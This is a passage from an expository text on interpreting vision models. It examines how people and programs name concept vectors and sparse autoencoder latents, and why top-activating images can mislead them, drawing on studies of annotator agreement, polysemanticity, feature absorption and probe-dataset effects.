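|---|---|---|
| Fits only the group's image, so the answer is right | 88.2% | 45% |
| Fits both or neither, so the person guesses | 11.6% | 50% |
| Fits only the outside image, so the answer is wrong | 0.2% | 5% |
| Expected accuracy | 94% | 70% |

The second column assumes that half of the hard negatives show something black and white without stripes, such as a panda. The right name, "striped", would score 100% in both columns. The wrong name scores 94% with random negatives, about the same as many of the real descriptions, and only the hard negatives show that it is wrong. Laina and colleagues report results with hard negatives for the ten-image version of the task but not for the descriptions, so their results don't show how many of the human-written descriptions were wrong in this way.

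### Letting people form the groups

In all of these tests, an algorithm grouped the images, and people had to accept the grouping. In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) let people make the groups themselves.

They used a network that classifies photographs of birds. For each of 12 species, they attached a small extra network that compresses 4,096 activations into five learned features and reproduces the class score from those five, with almost no change in accuracy. For each photograph, they then kept the features that together account for at least 90% of the positive part of the score, usually one to three features. Each of these gave one heatmap, for a total of 1,502 across the 12 species.

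Five annotators saw all the heatmaps for a species on one screen, without knowing which feature had produced which heatmap. They dragged the heatmaps into groups and named the groups. They could also leave heatmaps out, and in most species each annotator left roughly 20% to 40% unnamed. Some of these highlighted the edge of the picture or an unremarkable bit of background. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few similar ones to form a group.

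The annotators mostly left the same heatmaps unnamed. The most common outcome was that all five people named a heatmap, and the next most common was that none of them did. So whether a heatmap gets a name seems to depend much more on the heatmap than on the annotator. Requiring a caption for every concept would hide this, because most people will write something if they have to.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two annotators by matching one's groups to the other's so that matched groups shared as many heatmaps as possible. On average, 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named fell into matched groups. This rose to 91% when one annotator's group could match several of the other's, for example if one had a single group for "head" and the other had separate groups for "eye" and "beak".

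The names matched less well than the groups. Only 57% of the paired groups, weighted by the number of heatmaps they shared, had names with the same meaning, such as "beak" and "nose". The average for individual species ranged from 30% for the green-tailed towhee to 98% for the red-winged blackbird. The overall figure was 98% when names also counted as compatible if one covered part of the other, as "wing" does with "wing and eye". That standard is generous, since a person who reads "wing" won't know to look at the eye. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues advise against trusting the exact words from one annotator to the next.

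Because the annotators didn't know which feature lay behind each heatmap, the study can also be used to check whether one name is enough for each feature. The measure is the share of named heatmaps that fall in their feature's largest group, meaning the group to which an annotator assigned the most of its heatmaps. This share averaged 37% for the common tern and 77% for the red-winged blackbird, the best case. An analyst who gave each of the common tern's features one name would have left out more than half of what they saw in the individual heatmaps. Some of these differences may be trivial, because the eye and the head are next to each other and a blurry heatmap covers both. Still, the analyst could not have discovered the problem from a short row of top images.

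Naming the concepts makes it possible to count the reasons behind a classifier's decisions. With one annotator's names, "eye" alone accounted for 88% of the network's decisions about the black-capped vireo. A bird expert can judge whether the eye is enough to identify the species, and if it isn't, the classifier may fail on other photographs. But the annotators' names for this species agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so another annotator's names for the same heatmaps could have produced a quite different summary.

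### Directions without a name

Annotators waste time on directions that no word describes. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, tried to predict which directions these were before showing them to anyone.

They wanted to build a classifier out of properties that people can name, such as "spotted". They used measurements of colour and layout rather than the activations of a neural network, but the naming problem is much the same. Their system looks for classes that it currently confuses, finds a boundary that splits them into two groups, and asks a person how the groups differ. If the person can name the difference, the system adds it to its vocabulary.

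The display divides the direction perpendicular to the boundary into 15 steps, from far on one side to far on the other, and shows three photographs for each step. The system picks the photographs that are closest to typical in all other respects, so that, as far as possible, only the property in question changes from left to right. An annotator therefore sees weak, middling and strong examples in order, whereas a row of top images shows only the strongest.

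Parikh and Grauman produced every split their system could propose for two small datasets, one of outdoor scenes and one of animals. Each dataset had eight classes and two kinds of measurement, which gave 247 splits for each combination of dataset and measurement, or 988 in all. Twenty people looked at each split, named the property that changed, and rated how obvious it was from 1 ("very subtle") to 4 ("obvious"). The scale had no "unnameable" option because the researchers wanted people to try every time. They counted a split as nameable if its average rating was above 3.

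About 12 of the 20 people gave the same word for the 50 most obvious properties, and about 6 did for the 50 subtlest. People agreed more closely on how obvious a property was than on what to call it. The bird annotators similarly agreed on which heatmaps to leave out. People could not name one split, which put elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other. No ordinary word describes the difference, though the measurements separated the two sets well enough for a classifier to use.

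The prediction step assumes that nameable directions resemble one another. The system fits a statistical model to the directions that people have already named, and shows a person a new direction only if it is probable enough under this model. The predictions were better than chance for all four combinations of dataset and measurement. With this filter, people accepted a larger share of the proposals and named more properties for the same effort.

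Parikh and Grauman could skip the unnamed directions without leaving any of their classifier unexplained, because it used only the properties that had names. It was less accurate, though, than a version that used every direction, named or not. An existing classifier goes on using the unnamed directions whether or not an analyst looks at them, so filtering for nameability saves the analyst time but leaves part of the classifier unexplained. It would make more sense to use predictions of nameability to decide which directions to look at first.

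### What experts recognise

Some concepts have suitable names that most people don't know. Recognising these concepts takes knowledge of what the pictures show, and medical scans are a likely source of examples.

Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of Merlin, a model that turns an abdominal CT scan into 2,048 numbers. They kept the latents that predicted at least one later disease and tried to name them automatically by having a language model read the radiology reports for scans with high and with zero concept scores and describe how they differed. For 52.5% of the image concepts, the description was accurate enough to sort reports from other patients into high and zero scores at least 75% of the time.

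That left nearly half of the image concepts without an adequate name. One of them, I76, was associated with later sepsis and bacterial pneumonia, which prompted radiologists to look at the scans themselves. They saw severely distended bowel loops full of fluid. The reports hadn't mentioned this consistently, so neither a person nor a machine could have been expected to find it by reading them. To a person without medical training, the scans would presumably have looked like any other abdominal scans.

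Holland and colleagues say that radiologists could identify a meaning for many of the concepts that the reports failed to explain, but they don't say how many concepts this was or how many radiologists took part. I76 is therefore better evidence that experts can interpret such a concept than of how often they do. The latent's link with infections was also already known when the radiologists examined the scans it had retrieved, which could have influenced what they saw.

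Experts couldn't name every latent. I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases in the study, more than any other latent. The researchers inspected scans with high scores and covered small blocks within 15 of them to find where the score came from. It depended mainly on the spleen, the liver, the duodenum and nearby veins. The researchers could locate the pattern but not identify it, and they listed it as an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning something around the liver and bile ducts.

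### The hours of work

Suppose an analyst wants names for 25 concepts in each of 500 classes, which is 12,500 concepts. If five annotators each spend one minute on every concept, the work takes about 1,040 hours in total, or 26 40-hour weeks. The one minute is an assumption and has to cover looking at the images, thinking of candidates and typing a name. An unfamiliar texture could easily take longer. The same assumption gives the following totals for other sets of concepts.

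| Concepts to name | Number | One annotator | Five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5 most important for each of 500 classes | 2,500 | 42 hours | 208 hours |
| All 25 for each of 500 classes | 12,500 | 208 hours | 1,042 hours |
| Every latent of the aircraft autoencoder | 8,192 | 137 hours | 683 hours |
| An autoencoder with 100,000 latents | 100,000 | 1,667 hours | 8,333 hours |

Using one annotator instead of five would save four fifths of the time, but ACE's results show why that is risky. If 56% of people would give the most common word for a concept, a single annotator has a 44% chance of giving a different one. At the same rate, three or more of five annotators would give the most common word only 61% of the time. Someone also has to spend time deciding which answers count as synonyms.

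Testing the names can take longer than writing them. Laina and colleagues collected 60 answers for each group in each version of their task, and their whole study involved 12,000 different tasks and 25,829 participants. Sixty answers for each of 12,500 names would come to 750,000 answers. Even if we again assume ten seconds per answer, that would take about 2,080 hours, twice as long as the naming. Parikh and Grauman needed nearly 20,000 responses for two datasets with eight classes each. Avoiding this much human work is a large part of the appeal of machine-written names.

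An analyst can also name fewer concepts by calculating importance scores first and naming only the highest-scoring vectors. A person can't make use of thousands of names anyway. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in studies with people that explanations became much less useful once they involved more than 32 concepts.

Ghorbani and colleagues' results suggest that a network relies heavily on a few concepts per class. When they removed the segments belonging to each class's five most important concepts from 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously got right. Naming only those five concepts per class would cut the work on 500 classes from 1,042 hours to 208. But anyone looking for unexpected behaviour could miss a concept that matters in only a few photographs, such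 as a watermark, because it may rank too low to be examined.

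## Checking what the vector responds to beyond its top images

A name can fit all of a vector's top images and still be too narrow, because other things also raise the concept score, or too broad, because it covers things on which the vector scores zero. An analyst can find out whether the name is too narrow by looking at more of the images with a score above zero. To find out whether it is too broad, the analyst needs to search for images that fit the name, whatever their score.

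### Twenty striped animals

In a hypothetical example, a sparse autoencoder latent has a score above zero on 2,000 of the 50,000 images in the probe dataset, and its top 20 images all show striped animals. Most people would name it "striped animals" or "stripes". Before choosing either name, the analyst ranks the 2,000 images by score, takes every twentieth one, and sorts those 100 by what they show.

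| What the image shows | Images in the sample | Estimate for all 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped animals | 35 | 700 |
| Striped cloth or fences | 25 | 500 |
| No stripes | 40 | 800 |

"Striped animals" fits about a third of the active images, and "stripes" fits 60%. With a sample of 100, the true share of images without stripes could plausibly be between about 31% and 50%. Even at 31%, more than 600 of the images that the vector responds to would have no stripes.

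The top 20 images, which all show striped animals, didn't reveal this. They are 1% of the active images but weren't chosen at random. If they had been, finding only striped animals would be good evidence that at most about 14% of the active images show anything else. The share estimated from the sample is 65%.

Whether the vector is polysemantic depends on what the 40 images without stripes show. A broader name such as "repeating pattern" might cover both these and the stripes if they show nets and brick walls, but no single name will fit if they show coffee cups.

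The sample doesn't show whether "stripes" is also too broad. About 1,200 of the active images show stripes. If the probe dataset contains only 1,200 striped images, the vector responds to all of them, but if it contains 6,000, the vector scores zero on four out of five. To find out, the analyst must search the 50,000 images for stripes without using the concept score. Every striped image with a score of zero is a hard negative that counts against the name.

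Sorting 100 images at ten seconds each takes about 17 minutes. Doing this for all 8,192 latents of the aircraft autoencoder would take nearly 2,300 hours, so most analysts would have to reserve the check for the vectors that matter most.

### Further down the ranking

Real units also respond to different things further down the ranking. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) describe a program that names units automatically. In an appendix, they compared the names of the most interpretable units in one layer of each of two networks with random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the ranking. The names fitted the top 0.1% quite well, but many images in the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things that were only slightly related to the name. Colour names fitted these lower-ranked images better than object names did.

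Some of this drift is unavoidable. ImageNet's validation set, a common probe dataset, has 50,000 images, 50 per class. A unit that responded perfectly to one class would run out of images of that class after the top 0.1%, and the rest of the top 1% would have to show something else. Oikarinen and Weng make a similar point about their own probe images. A fixed percentage is also a poor choice for sparse latents. The top 5% for the striped vector would be 2,500 images, 500 of which score zero.

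Names based on the top images can be too narrow even for simple patterns. The program called one early unit "zebra", although the unit probably just detects stripes. It called another "underwater", although "blue" was probably closer, and human annotators made the same mistake.

Images from the middle of the range can also reveal a learned association that the top images don't show. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a small network to classify white squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position indicated the shape, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The researchers then ranked images by their score for "square". The top six were all large squares, and they weren't concentrated on the left. Six random images with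 scores around zero included three of other shapes on the left, where the network had learned to expect squares.

Six images is a very small sample, and the unit was the network's output for a known class rather than a discovered vector. But the researchers had planted the bias themselves, so they knew what was missing from the top images. Someone who saw only those six might have wondered about size but would have had no reason to suspect position.

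### Five ranges of activation

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the whole range systematically. They used the annotated scenes of ADE20K and units from the last layer of the network ResNet18. For each unit, they sorted all the non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means. For each range, a search program then looked for the best combination of three labels, such as "black or blue or grey". It scored each combination by its intersection over union,

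IoU = |M ∩ S| / |M ∪ S|,

where M is the set of all pixels whose activation falls in the range and S is the set of all pixels that fit the description. An IoU of 1 means that the two sets are identical.

In the weakest activation range, 93% of the units got a description that was mostly a list of colours, compared with 37% in the second range and 1% in the third. The program returned the same kind of description for untrained networks, so La Rosa and colleagues call the weakest activations unspecialised, meaning that the unit isn't detecting anything in particular. In the stronger ranges, some units gradually became more selective, such as unit 455, which responded to streets in increasingly specific settings. Unit 368 instead responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

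Mu and Andreas had earlier judged 31% of units to be polysemantic from their highest activations alone. When La Rosa and colleagues inspected the descriptions for all five ranges of 128 random units, they judged about 85% to be polysemantic. They can't have counted a unit as polysemantic just because a description listed colours, since 93% of units had such a list in the weakest range and about 15% were still judged not to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. The descriptions were also rough, with an average IoU of only 0.09 in the strongest range. The exact percentage therefore deserves little weight, but the increase is large enough to suggest that looking only at the strongest activations misses a lot of polysemanticity.

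If the 40 images without stripes all score just above zero on the striped vector, their scores may be a weak background response of the kind that La Rosa and colleagues found. If some of them rank near the top, the vector probably responds to something besides stripes. The analyst should therefore record the score of each sampled image along with what the image shows.

### How much the lower scores matter

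An analyst could reasonably ignore the lower scores if they hardly affected the classifier. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50. They set the activation of one unit at a time to zero and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. (The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer.) The impact I(x) of a unit on image x combines the two changes. The share of the unit's total impact that comes from the fraction β of images with the highest activations is

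TI(β) = Σ |I(x)| over the top fraction β ÷ Σ |I(x)| over all images.

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last group of layers | Share of impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
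| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images have more than eight times the average impact, but together they account for about 0.25% of the total because there are so few of them. More than a fifth of the total impact comes from the half of the images with the lowest activations.

A unit can also respond to a different concept at lower activations. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Unit 140 is more consistent and responds to different kinds of birds at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing each unit with a short weighted list of concepts instead of one name, so the description of unit 136 could include both skiing and dogs.

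These percentages don't carry over directly to sparse latents. Setting the striped vector's score to zero would change nothing on the 48,000 images where it is already zero, so its entire effect comes from the other 2,000. But even if the effect on each of the top 20 images were eight times the average for those 2,000, the top 20 would account for only 8% of the total.

### Splitting and absorption

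A latent in a sparse autoencoder can respond only to stripes but not to all stripes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, describe two ways this can happen. In feature splitting, several latents share a single concept. In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept fails to respond to some examples because a more specialised latent responds to them instead.

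An attribute can be split across several latents. For the attribute "striped belly" in photographs of birds, one latent might respond to the stripes and another to the belly, so neither matches the attribute alone. An attribute can also be split by setting. If one latent responds to stripes on animals and another to stripes on cloth, the name "stripes" is too broad for either.

Absorption happens because the autoencoder is trained to use few latents. Suppose a layer represents a tiger as s + t, where s is the direction for stripes and t is everything else about tigers. The two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The autoencoder can reconstruct the tiger with one latent for s and one for t, each with a score of 1, so a penalty equal to the sum of the scores is 2.

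Alternatively, the tiger latent's vector can point along s + t. If training keeps each latent's vector at length 1, this latent needs a score of √2 ≈ 1.41 to produce the same reconstruction, but the stripes latent can stay at zero, so the penalty is lower. In a TopK autoencoder, which has no such penalty, the second solution frees one of the K places for another latent.

The stripes latent would then respond to zebras, shirts and fences but not to tigers. The name "stripes" would fit all of its top images but wrongly imply that it responds to tigers. Few people looking at the top images would notice that tigers are missing, and a sample of the active images wouldn't contain any either. The analyst would have to find images of tigers and check their scores.

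Klotz and colleagues found evidence of splitting in autoencoders trained on the outputs of CLIP, a network that learned from images and captions. They used bird photographs that people had annotated with attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part. For each attribute, they first found the single latent whose activating images matched it best, and then the best group of up to three latents. The groups matched better in all four autoencoder designs they tested. Having more latents to choose from also makes a chance match more likely, so they subtracted the score an untrained autoencoder reached by the same procedure.

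### A different probe dataset

The apparent concept can change even if the vector stays the same. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into 768 activations. They ran sentences from four collections through BERT and read the ten from each collection that activated a given unit most.

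For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meanings of particular songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and reported events, such as talks over a new football stadium. The top sentences from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have given the unit a clear name with some confidence. On average, the units had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

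The researchers also tested random directions. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for units and 14% for sets of ten random sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT represents sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction are related. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the related sentences differ from one collection to the next.

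Merging the collections would not necessarily solve the problem. In 62% of the comparisons between two collections, the ranges of their ten highest scores didn't overlap, so a merged top ten would come entirely from one collection.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found something similar in vision. They labelled 123 units of a scene classifier twice, first with concepts from ADE20K and then with concepts from Pascal, both collections of annotated photographs. Each time, a unit's label was the concept with the highest IoU for its strongest activations. For 60 of the 123 units, the two labels were very different. Unit 239 was "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 384 was "washer" and "bicycle".

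A polysemantic unit that responds to both pool tables and horses could produce this result. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this explanation, but found that the concept from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04, the method's threshold for a response. That doesn't rule out polysemanticity, because IoU is necessarily low for rare concepts. If a dataset contains only a few horses, S is tiny, and the IoU stays low even if the unit responds to every horse. The datasets do differ a lot in what they contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images.

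The results depend on the dataset even when the analyst starts from a named concept. Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained TCAV vectors for 32 concepts on each of the two datasets, and the two vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. They recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data. If the analyst had tested the striped vector on pictures of clothes and furniture, the top 20 images might all have shown striped cloth.

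### Why the highest scores don't determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing exactly which inputs give the highest and lowest possible scores is generally not enough to predict the scores of other inputs.

The inputs with the highest and lowest scores don't determine how the inputs in between score. For example, let the input be a single number t between 0 and 1, and compare f(t) = t with g(t) = t¹⁰. Both increase throughout, from a minimum of 0 at t = 0 to a maximum of 1 at t = 1. But at t = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is about 0.11, so someone who knew only the two extremes couldn't tell whether the score at 0.8 was closer to the maximum or the minimum.

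The theorem covers much larger classes of functions, including those that neural networks compute. Let D be any rule for predicting a whole function from its two extreme inputs and their scores. For every function f in one of these classes, the class contains another function f′ with the same extremes, for which the largest error of D is at least

(f′_max − f′_min) / 2.

A person who always guessed the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores would never be off by more than half the difference between them. Knowing which inputs produce those scores doesn't lower this maximum error. Among the classes of functions that Geirhos and colleagues list, only constant functions and straight-line functions of a single number always allow good predictions.

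The proof covers synthesised images, but a vector's top photographs constrain its other scores about as little. The striped vector would have the same top 20 images whether its scores on the other 49,980 were all zero or all just below the twentieth image's score.

The theorem describes the worst case. Real networks often respond similarly to similar images. This helps explain why participants in Borowski and colleagues' study could use top photographs to recognise other strongly activating ones about nine times out of ten. Top images can support a good guess about images that resemble them, but they guarantee nothing about the rest. Geirhos and colleagues also note that it is possible to manipulate which natural images rank highest.

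### Whether discovered vectors are cleaner

Much of this evidence concerns single units, and researchers look for concept vectors partly because single units are often polysemantic. Defenders of concept discovery could therefore argue that top images are a better guide for discovered vectors than for single units.

O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) provide some support for this in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They took the 100 images that most activated a unit of Inception-V3, clustered them by their activations across the whole layer, and averaged the activations in each cluster to get a vector. Unit 35 responded to apples, sports scenes and a few net-like patterns. The method produced one vector for apples and one for sports, and the top images for each vector showed only that theme. It discarded the net-like patterns because only three images showed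 them.

Eight people, three of them experts, then judged vectors from the first eight units. They found the intruder among the top images every time and agreed with a proposed label 97% of the time. This suggests that the top images were coherent, although eight people answering ten questions each is not much evidence.

The study showed participants only the highest-scoring images, so it didn't test what the vectors respond to at lower scores. The vectors also came from only the top 100 of about 130,000 images. Activations in this layer are never negative, so a vector made by averaging them gives practically every image a positive score. The apple vector could respond moderately to many other things without affecting the participants' answers.

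Sparse autoencoder latents are more likely to respond to a single concept across their whole range of scores, because most of those scores are exactly zero. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers and reports that sparsity can reveal interpretable features in images as well as in text. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* found that several latents matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but polysemanticity remained a limitation.

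Klotz and colleagues tested the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that strongly activate a latent resemble one another. Averaged over all latents, it barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones or from random activations. The score was designed for individual latents, so averaging it may be unfair. But the result fits with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that coherent top examples were just as easy to find for random directions in BERT as for real units.

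Larger autoencoders don't necessarily have cleaner latents. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as expected. They tested autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents. With the TopK design, larger autoencoders matched the annotations better up to 2,048 latents, but their response to the edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. The JumpReLU design, which learns a separate threshold for each latent, didn't show this sharp fall.

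In a second test, Klotz and colleagues removed objects from everyday scenes. As the number of latents grew, three of the four designs eventually responded less reliably, although the match with the annotations improved. They therefore recommend moderate sizes. Their largest autoencoders had half as many latents as the one for aircraft, and far fewer than those with 100,000 or more, so it is unclear how reliably latents in such large autoencoders would respond to the same edits.

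## Separating the things that the top images have in common

Looking further down the ranking helps when a vector responds to different things at different scores, but not when every image with a score above zero shows the same thing. Images of the same object also tend to share its parts, colour, texture, background and even the way it was photographed, and names for all of these may fit the images equally well.

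### Six names for nine images

In an invented example, a vector's top nine images all show pink flamingos in shallow water, photographed with a long lens that blurs the background. At least six names fit all nine: "flamingo" (the object), "curved neck" (a part), "pink" (the colour), "feathers" (the texture), "shallow water" (the background) and "blurred background" (the photographic style). These six names form 15 pairs. To decide between the two names in a pair, the analyst needs an image that fits one but not the other. The table covers each pair once. In the test images, everything except the hedge is in sharp focus.

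| Test image | A high score favours | over |
|---|---|---|
| White swan on grass | Curved neck | Flamingo |
| Pink bucket on a tiled floor | Pink | Flamingo, curved neck |
| Brown owl on a branch | Feathers | Flamingo, curved neck, pink |
| Empty lagoon | Shallow water | Flamingo, curved neck, pink, feathers |
| Bicycle in front of a blurred hedge | Blurred background | All five other names |

A low score favours the names in the last column. If all five images score low, "flamingo" is the only one of the six names left. But the vector might instead respond to a combination, such as pink feathers, and the analyst would need a sixth image, perhaps of a pink feather boa, to test that. The analyst can only test names that somebody has thought of. Using several images for each row is also safer, since a single image of a bucket might score high because of the tiles.

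Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used real images in this way. One latent for CLIP responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. "Brazil" and "South America" both fit these images, but the latent didn't respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which favours "Brazil". The researchers then looked for a similar latent for DINOv2 and found one that responded to the Brazilian images, but its top ImageNet images were of lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian images might have called both latents "Brazil".

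One latent in the aircraft autoencoder needs the same kind of test. According to *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, the latent's top 50 patches mostly show rear landing gear, and all of them come from Boeing 737s. Testing the latent on images of another type of airliner's rear landing gear would help to decide between "rear landing gear" and "part of a Boeing 737".

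### What the basketball crops can establish

In ACE's basketball example, jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training photographs. At that rate, nine random basketball photographs would all contain one about 69% of the time. So even if a vector responded only to the ball, its top nine photographs would probably all show jerseys.

Cropping helps here because the jersey and the ball are in different parts of the image. ACE's segments show jerseys without the ball, so "ball" can't be the right name for that cluster. But cropping can't separate properties that occupy the same place. For example, a segment that shows a jersey also shows brightly coloured cloth, large lettering and part of a person's chest.

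The crops alone show only that the network's activations for these segments are similar. Ghorbani and colleagues needed TCAV scores to show that the jersey direction affects the "basketball" score, and the 50 whole photographs to suggest why. Seeing that two things occur together in the training data wouldn't have been enough either. Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, but it mattered little to the classification compared with the lettering on the van.

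Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether important concepts alone are enough for a prediction. For each of 100 classes, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background. In 20 classes, the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. In more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, while guessing among 1,000 classes would get 0.1% right. Jerseys were among the concepts that seemed to be enough for a prediction.

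This is good evidence that the network can recognise "basketball" without a ball or a court. It doesn't show which property of the jerseys is responsible, since the pasted segments still had their colour, cloth and lettering. Pictures of plain vests and of numbered football shirts would help separate these properties.

### Cues that people can't see

A network can also use patterns that people overlook, so people's lists of possible names may not include the right one. *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations* (Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars, 2021) studies high-frequency patterns, which neural networks detect easily but people have trouble noticing. These patterns are changes in brightness over very short distances, such as from one row of pixels to the next.

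The researchers first made a dataset with one obvious cue and one subtle cue. For one class, they took photographs of faces, dimmed regularly spaced rows of pixels by 10%, and placed a small white square at a random position in each photograph. The other class consisted of unaltered faces. A small vision transformer learned to distinguish the classes perfectly.

The network's heatmaps mostly covered the face and background, and their measured overlap with the white square was 0.00, even though someone comparing the two classes would probably name the difference "white square". Wang and colleagues then smoothed all the images with a filter that removes fine patterns but keeps edges, and retrained the network. Its accuracy was 99.8%, and the heatmaps now highlighted the square.

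The researchers found a similar problem with a more realistic task, distinguishing photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. A network trained on the original images was right 99.97% of the time, but only 50% when they smoothed the test images. They concluded that it relied mainly on high frequencies. Part of the drop could also be because the network had never seen smoothed images in training. A network trained on smoothed images reached 98.57%, so the cues that remained after smoothing, which may include odd teeth and mismatched earrings, were nearly sufficient.

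Heatmaps are a poor guide to a pattern that covers the whole image. When Wang and colleagues deleted the 20% of pixels that the first network's heatmaps ranked highest, its accuracy stayed at around 99%. Deleting a random 20% reduced accuracy to chance, because the scattered gaps disrupted the fine pattern everywhere. An analyst who cropped the images to the highlighted areas would have been studying areas the network didn't need.

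The researchers also showed 84 people heatmaps from both networks and asked which were closer to their own idea of why a face was fake. About 82% mostly chose heatmaps from the network trained on smoothed images. That network is therefore easier to explain, but it doesn't explain the first one. An analyst with an existing classifier could instead smooth a vector's top images and recompute their concept scores. A large drop would be a sign that a name based on the visible content may be wrong.

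### How often people guess correctly

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) measured how often people draw correct conclusions about a model from groups of similar images. The participants were looking for the model's weaknesses rather than naming concept vectors, but they also had to work out what a set of images stood for.

The model detected objects in everyday photographs. The researchers chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they used two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar images on which the model often missed the object. Random samples of the model's errors served as a baseline. The three methods each supplied four groups per object, for a combined total of 60.

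Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning took part. Each saw the top 20 images from 12 groups, with the errors marked, and described the kind of image they thought the model did worse on. This gave 180 hypotheses, three for each group.

To test a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues looked for photographs of the same object that fitted the description, whether or not the model had failed on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general. They found at least 15 suitable photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

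| Source of the images | Share of tested hypotheses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All three | 51% (70 of 136) |

The students did better with Domino than with random errors, and this was the only statistically significant difference. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses they tested were wrong.

A description that fitted the group well was no more likely to be correct. Across the two algorithms, 61% of all tested hypotheses were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images.

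Suppose, for example, that a model detects 70% of all trains and also 70% of trains in snow. If there are 200 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 60 of them. An algorithm that looks for similar errors could return 20 of those 60. Everyone describing them would write "trains in snow", and the description would fit all 20 images, but the model is no worse at detecting trains in snow than other trains. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms mislead people in this way, by selecting errors that don't represent the whole group.

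The top images are chosen for their high concept scores, so a name that fits all of them can still be too broad.

The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and three different ones for 30%. They all agreed on "broccoli on pizza", for example. Several participants wanted to see more than 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve others to check a hypothesis. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future tools could search for images that contradict a hypothesis, as hard negatives can contradict a name.

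### Editing a photograph

A test image usually differs from the top images in many ways. An intervention is more controlled because the analyst changes one thing and measures the result. The meaning of the result depends on what they change and measure.

| What the analyst changes | What the analyst measures | What this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph | The concept score | What excites the vector |
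| The photograph | The class score | Whether the classifier depends on the changed property, by any route |
| The concept score inside the network | A picture drawn from the altered activations | Which visible property the vector adds |
| The concept score inside the network | The class score | Whether the classifier uses the vector |

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, edit photographs with Stable Diffusion, a generator that turns random noise and a text prompt into a realistic image. They first find noise and settings that reproduce a real photograph. They then adjust these gradually to raise or lower the activation of one unit. In simplified form, they look for the image x that maximises

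φ(x) − w‖S ⊙ (x − x₀)‖²,

where φ(x) is the unit's activation and x₀ is the original photograph. S is a mask that is close to 1 on the main object and close to 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the mask and the difference pixel by pixel, and w sets the weight of the second term. That term penalises changes to the object, so most of the editing happens in the background. To lower the activation, they replace φ(x) with −φ(x).

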